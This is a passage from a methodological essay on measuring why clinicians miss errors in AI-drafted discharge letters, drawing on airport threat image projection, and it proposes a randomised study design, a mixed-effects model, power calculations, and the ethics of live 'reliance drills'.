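Suppose that 55% of the doctors who missed the error choose "daily". Some of them will have guessed, so researchers also ask doctors who never saw the letter to guess what it contained. If 10% of those doctors choose "daily", the share of misses in which the doctor had taken in the wrong word is about

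(0.55 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) = 0.50.

In the other half, the doctor skipped the line, misread it or forgot it. The estimate assumes that both groups guess "daily" equally often, but doctors who missed the error may know less about methotrexate and so guess it more often. If their guessing rate were 30%, the estimate would fall to 36%. The two groups therefore need similar scores on a test of medical knowledge.

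Researchers can then point to the line and ask whether it is right. They should ask about some correct lines as well, or doctors will learn to answer "wrong" every time. The two answers together narrow down the cause of each miss.

| | Calls the line wrong when asked | Calls the line right when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the line | She read it and knew enough to catch it, but did not doubt or check it | She read it but lacked the knowledge to reject it |
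| Does not recognise it | She probably skipped or misread it | She may have skipped it, but reading it might not have helped |

Researchers have to wait until the reviews are over to run this test, because it would reveal which lines they care about. But the longer they wait, the more often a reviewer will fail to recognise a line because she has forgotten it.

### False threats in real luggage

Airports have planted false targets in screeners' real work for at least two decades. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the machine inserted it. If it did, she inspects the same bag again without the picture. Airports use the system to measure performance and to counter the prevalence effect by making threats appear more often.

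Early results showed that such a measure can easily be unreliable. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) compared each screener's hit rate on odd and even days. For 333 screeners of cabin bags, the correlation between the two was only 0.33 after seven months. For 74 screeners of hold baggage, it was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen.

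The cabin images were probably too easy, since nearly everyone scored close to the maximum. The hold system used harder images and always showed a given bomb in the same position in the same bag. It also included harmless test bags, so researchers could measure false alarms. The cabin system could not measure them properly, because a screener who stopped a bag without a false image might have found a real knife. Cabin screeners raised alarms on 0% to 19% of such bags, so some of the high hit rates may have come from a readiness to raise alarms.

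*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million fake threat images that 728 cabin baggage screeners saw over four years at a European airport. X-ray machines inserted the images into 2.9% of bags. In the first six months, a reliability of 0.7, where 1 means no random error, required 93 images per screener. In the last six months it required 189, because average hit rates had risen and screeners differed less from each other. A reliability of 0.9, which Buser and colleagues consider ideal for decisions about individuals, required 357 images per screener in the first six months and 728 in the last six.

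Screeners' hit rates on false images predicted how well they caught real objects. In about 1,200 covert tests, people tried to smuggle threats through the checkpoint, and screeners found 79% of them. A hit rate one standard deviation higher raised a screener's odds of finding the threat by almost half, which would take an average screener from 79% to about 85%. But screeners caught more of the false images than of the real objects, so a score of 90% does not mean someone would catch 90% of real threats.

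One possible reason is that some false images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this could undermine the method. In an earlier study, screeners judged about a third of the images at one airport unrealistic. A seeded error in an AI draft could also look fake, for instance if its style didn't match the sentences around it.

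### A study of discharge letters

The following design would test the main explanations together. It needs 300 clinicians, of whom 240 review AI-drafted discharge letters and 60 write letters without AI.

The researchers invent 80 patients, each with a short medical record, and have a language model draft a discharge letter of about 150 words for each. The letters are kept short because editing takes time. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in one simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a full visit note. Three clinicians independently check every letter against the record and correct it. For 48 of the patients, the researchers then create a second version with one serious error. A third of these core errors add content, a third alter it and a third leave something out. All conflict with the record, which reviewers can open beside the letter.

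At least a week before the first session, the clinicians complete questionnaires on need for cognition, conscientiousness and trust in AI. They also take a medical knowledge test that covers the facts behind the core errors, with many other questions mixed in so that the test doesn't reveal the errors.

Each reviewer then checks 40 letters in one session and the other 40 a month later. Everyone sees eight core errors in total, four per session, and the selection varies from person to person. The researchers randomise three conditions:

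- **Error frequency.** For half the reviewers, the core errors are the only ones, so 10% of letters are wrong. The other half see 24 additional errors, which makes 40% of their letters wrong.
- **Wording.** Half of each reviewer's letters are smoothly written and half are clumsy, with the same facts in both versions.
- **Time pressure.** Reviewers have 60 seconds per letter for half of each session and no limit for the other half, in random order.

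Reviewers must mark and correct what is wrong. The researchers score the marked error and the saved letter separately. A log records when each reviewer opens each part of the record. Forty of the reviewers also wear a dedicated eye tracker. The recognition test comes after the second session and covers that session's errors.

The 60 clinicians without AI each write 12 letters from the same records. These 720 letters, 15 for each core error, would show how often clinicians make the same mistakes without a draft. Omissions should be compared separately, because writers may leave out the same things, as they did more often than not in the audit of emergency discharge notes.

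### Which result would support which explanation

| Explanation | Supporting result |
|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Reviewers catch fewer errors late in a session, with and without the time limit |
| Prevalence effect | The group with rare errors catches fewer of the core errors and raises fewer false alarms |
| Time pressure | With 60 seconds per letter, reviewers catch fewer errors, open fewer records and recognise fewer of the lines they missed |
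| Automation bias | Without a time limit, reviewers leave the record closed, but recognise the missed line and call it wrong when asked; writers rarely make the same mistake |
| Complacency | Reviewers open the record less often after a long run of correct letters than after a short one |
| Fluent wording | Reviewers catch fewer errors in smooth letters than in clumsy ones |
| Misplaced trust | Reviewers who overestimate the AI check less, and miss more than colleagues with equal knowledge |
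| Personality | The same people miss errors in both sessions, and their trait scores predict who they are |
| Gaps in knowledge | Reviewers miss errors about facts that they got wrong in the earlier test, and still call those lines right when asked |

Several of these results could appear together, and some would be hard to tell apart. People tend to stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, and this prevalence effect can look like complacency. With this design, researchers would learn more about the conditions they randomise than about trust, traits and knowledge, which they only measure. For example, a reviewer who distrusts AI might also be more experienced and catch more errors for that reason.

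The design also doesn't test whether reviewers would accept the same errors from a person. Researchers could tell an extra group that a colleague wrote the letters, but they would have to ask afterwards whether the group believed it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment in which health professionals recognised 73% of GPT-3.5's replies to patients as AI-written, but only half of the real doctors' replies as human-written.

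### The statistical model

A simple comparison of catch rates would ignore the fact that some reviewers are better than others and some errors are harder than others. The usual solution is to model the log-odds of catching an error. If p is the chance that a particular reviewer catches a particular error, then

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = reviewer's ability − error's difficulty + effects of conditions and traits.

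Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and higher log-odds mean a higher chance. Suppose a reviewer's ability is 0.5, the methotrexate error has a difficulty of 1.0, and the reviewer's need for cognition adds 0.1. With frequent errors, clumsy wording and no time limit, her log-odds of catching the error are 0.5 − 1.0 + 0.1 = −0.4, or a 40% chance. If rare errors subtract 0.4, smooth wording 0.3 and the time limit 0.6, her log-odds fall to −1.7 and her chance falls to 15%.

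The model treats ability and difficulty as random effects, meaning that these reviewers and these errors are samples from many possible ones. Researchers often do this for people but forget to do it for errors. In the coding study, participants resolved between 8% and 75% of silent defects, depending on the task. If catch rates vary between errors with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average catch rate in a study with three errors would have a standard error of at least 11.5 points, even with 10,000 reviewers. With 48 errors, that minimum falls to 2.9 points.

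A reviewer who flagged every letter would appear to have high ability in this model, so the researchers also need to fit the same kind of model to the correct letters, with the log-odds of a false alarm as the outcome. Comparing the two models would show whether a condition changes reviewers' response criterion or their sensitivity.

### How many reviewers, and how many errors?

Studies of personality need far more people than most experiments on AI advice have had. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, the number of reviewers is about

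n = (2.80 ÷ z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)).

Researchers need about 194 reviewers to reliably detect a correlation of 0.20 (z = 0.203). With 44, the number of physicians in the first Lahore trial, they can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.41 or more. Schlicker and colleagues calculated in advance that 48 participants would be enough to detect a small difference in how their two groups changed as the AI got worse. That was reasonable for their question, but with 48 people they could reliably detect a correlation with a personality trait only if it were about 0.39 or higher.

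These figures assume perfect measurement. A reviewer who sees three seeded errors can only score 0, 1, 2 or 3, and luck will have a large influence on her score. If k is the number of errors and c is the average correlation between catching one error and catching another, the reliability of the score is

k × c ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which described the airport data well. With three errors and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the reliability is 0.6 ÷ 1.4, or 0.43. If the trait questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.30 will appear as about

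0.30 × √(0.8 × 0.43) ≈ 0.18,

and researchers will need about 250 reviewers to detect it. The table shows how more errors per reviewer would help.

| Seeded errors per reviewer | Reliability | True correlation of 0.30 appears as | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 540 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 250 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 160 |
| 24 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 125 |

In the first Lahore trial, only 22 physicians received flawed recommendations, three each. On these assumptions, the trial could have reliably detected a link between a trait and missing errors only if the true correlation was about 0.97 or higher. The trial was designed to measure the effect of the errors, and an experiment of that size is unlikely to show which kinds of people miss them.

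The assumed correlation of 0.2 between errors may be too optimistic. The published counts from the coding study imply a correlation of about 0.11 between catching one silent defect and catching the other, although with 35 people the true value could easily be 0 or 0.4. Buser and colleagues' figures imply only about 0.02 between false images. However, the two wrong recommendations that Swaroop and colleagues used as probes suggest much greater consistency, at least within one short session. With eight errors per reviewer, a correlation of 0.11 would raise the number of reviewers needed from 160 to about 220, still within the proposed study's 240, but a correlation of 0.02 would raise it to roughly 770. A pilot study should estimate this correlation before anyone recruits 300 clinicians.

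The randomised conditions need fewer people. If reviewers catch about half of the core errors, and the correlation between errors is 0.2, the study could reliably detect differences as small as about six percentage points due to wording or time pressure. For error frequency, the smallest detectable difference is about ten points, because each person experiences only one frequency. These estimates assume that wording and time pressure matter equally for all errors.

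### Realism in a simulation

Experiments usually contain too many errors. In Shen and colleagues' test, half of the reports had them. Even the proposed study's lower rate of 10% is high for serious errors. At 1%, each reviewer would have to check 800 letters to encounter eight errors, which would take 20 hours at a minute and a half per letter. Testing two error rates would at least show whether reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, but researchers should be cautious about extending the trend to 1%.

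Reviewers in a simulation also know they are being watched, which could make them more careful than in ordinary work, and that no patient exists, which could make them less careful. Participants in the coding study reported both reactions. After failing a task, one suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Another put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. These reactions may not cancel out, so the catch rate in a simulation could be higher or lower than in a clinic. Differences between randomised conditions are more likely to carry over to the clinic.

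A more lifelike simulation could help show why reviewers miss errors. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes a test inbox, separate from the live record system, where researchers can try out AI for patient messages without endangering patients. Clinicians could work through such an inbox between other tasks and with interruptions, instead of in a quiet room.

### Seeding errors in live care

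Hunter and colleagues propose going further with "reliance drills", in which an organisation secretly adds mistakes to AI output during real work. In their medical example, an AI drafts doctors' replies to patients' emails and inserts a small but important error into perhaps one in a thousand. The system stops the doctor from sending any email during the drill. Doctors can suspend drills when a message is urgent, and someone explains the exercise to them afterwards so that they don't become too suspicious of the AI. Hunter and colleagues accept that some work, such as controlling nuclear weapons, is too dangerous for live drills.

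Seeding one error in every thousand emails is realistic, but it provides little information about any one doctor. At 20 emails a day, she would see only four or five seeded errors a year. If the correlation between errors is 0.2, a score needs 36 errors to reach a reliability of 0.9, which would take about eight years. Sending a doctor on a course because she missed one or two would mostly punish bad luck. Fifty doctors would together see about 225 seeded errors a year, enough to estimate the department's catch rate to within about nine percentage points. Drills are therefore better suited to monitoring departments than individuals.

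A drill also doesn't show how the doctor would have done without AI. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone, but a doctor who accepts a seeded error might have made the same mistake unaided. They assume that doctors are accurate enough that this is unlikely. They also propose a trial with at least 150 medical students, in which some work without AI, some with AI, and some with AI and one or two drills followed by feedback. The trial would test whether drills make people rely on AI more sensibly or only make them reject more of its advice.

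The strongest objection is that a hospital would deliberately give doctors false information about real patients. Blocking the email keeps the patient from seeing the error, but the doctor may still remember it. If she reads that a patient takes methotrexate daily and the patient phones before the drill ends, she could repeat the mistake on the call. A seeded error may also distract her from a real one, because people who have found one problem often search less carefully for the next.

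Airports deal with the second problem by making the screener inspect the bag again without the false image. A hospital could similarly remove the seeded error as soon as the doctor flags it or tries to send the message, tell her what was false, and have her review the clean draft. It could also limit drills to details that nobody would act on before the message goes out, although this would exclude many of the errors that matter most.

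Researchers can avoid planting errors by comparing real drafts before and after review. O'Kane and colleagues cite evidence that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Such a comparison involves no deception and uses errors the software actually made. But the figures include only the errors the auditors found, and auditors can miss errors just as other reviewers do.
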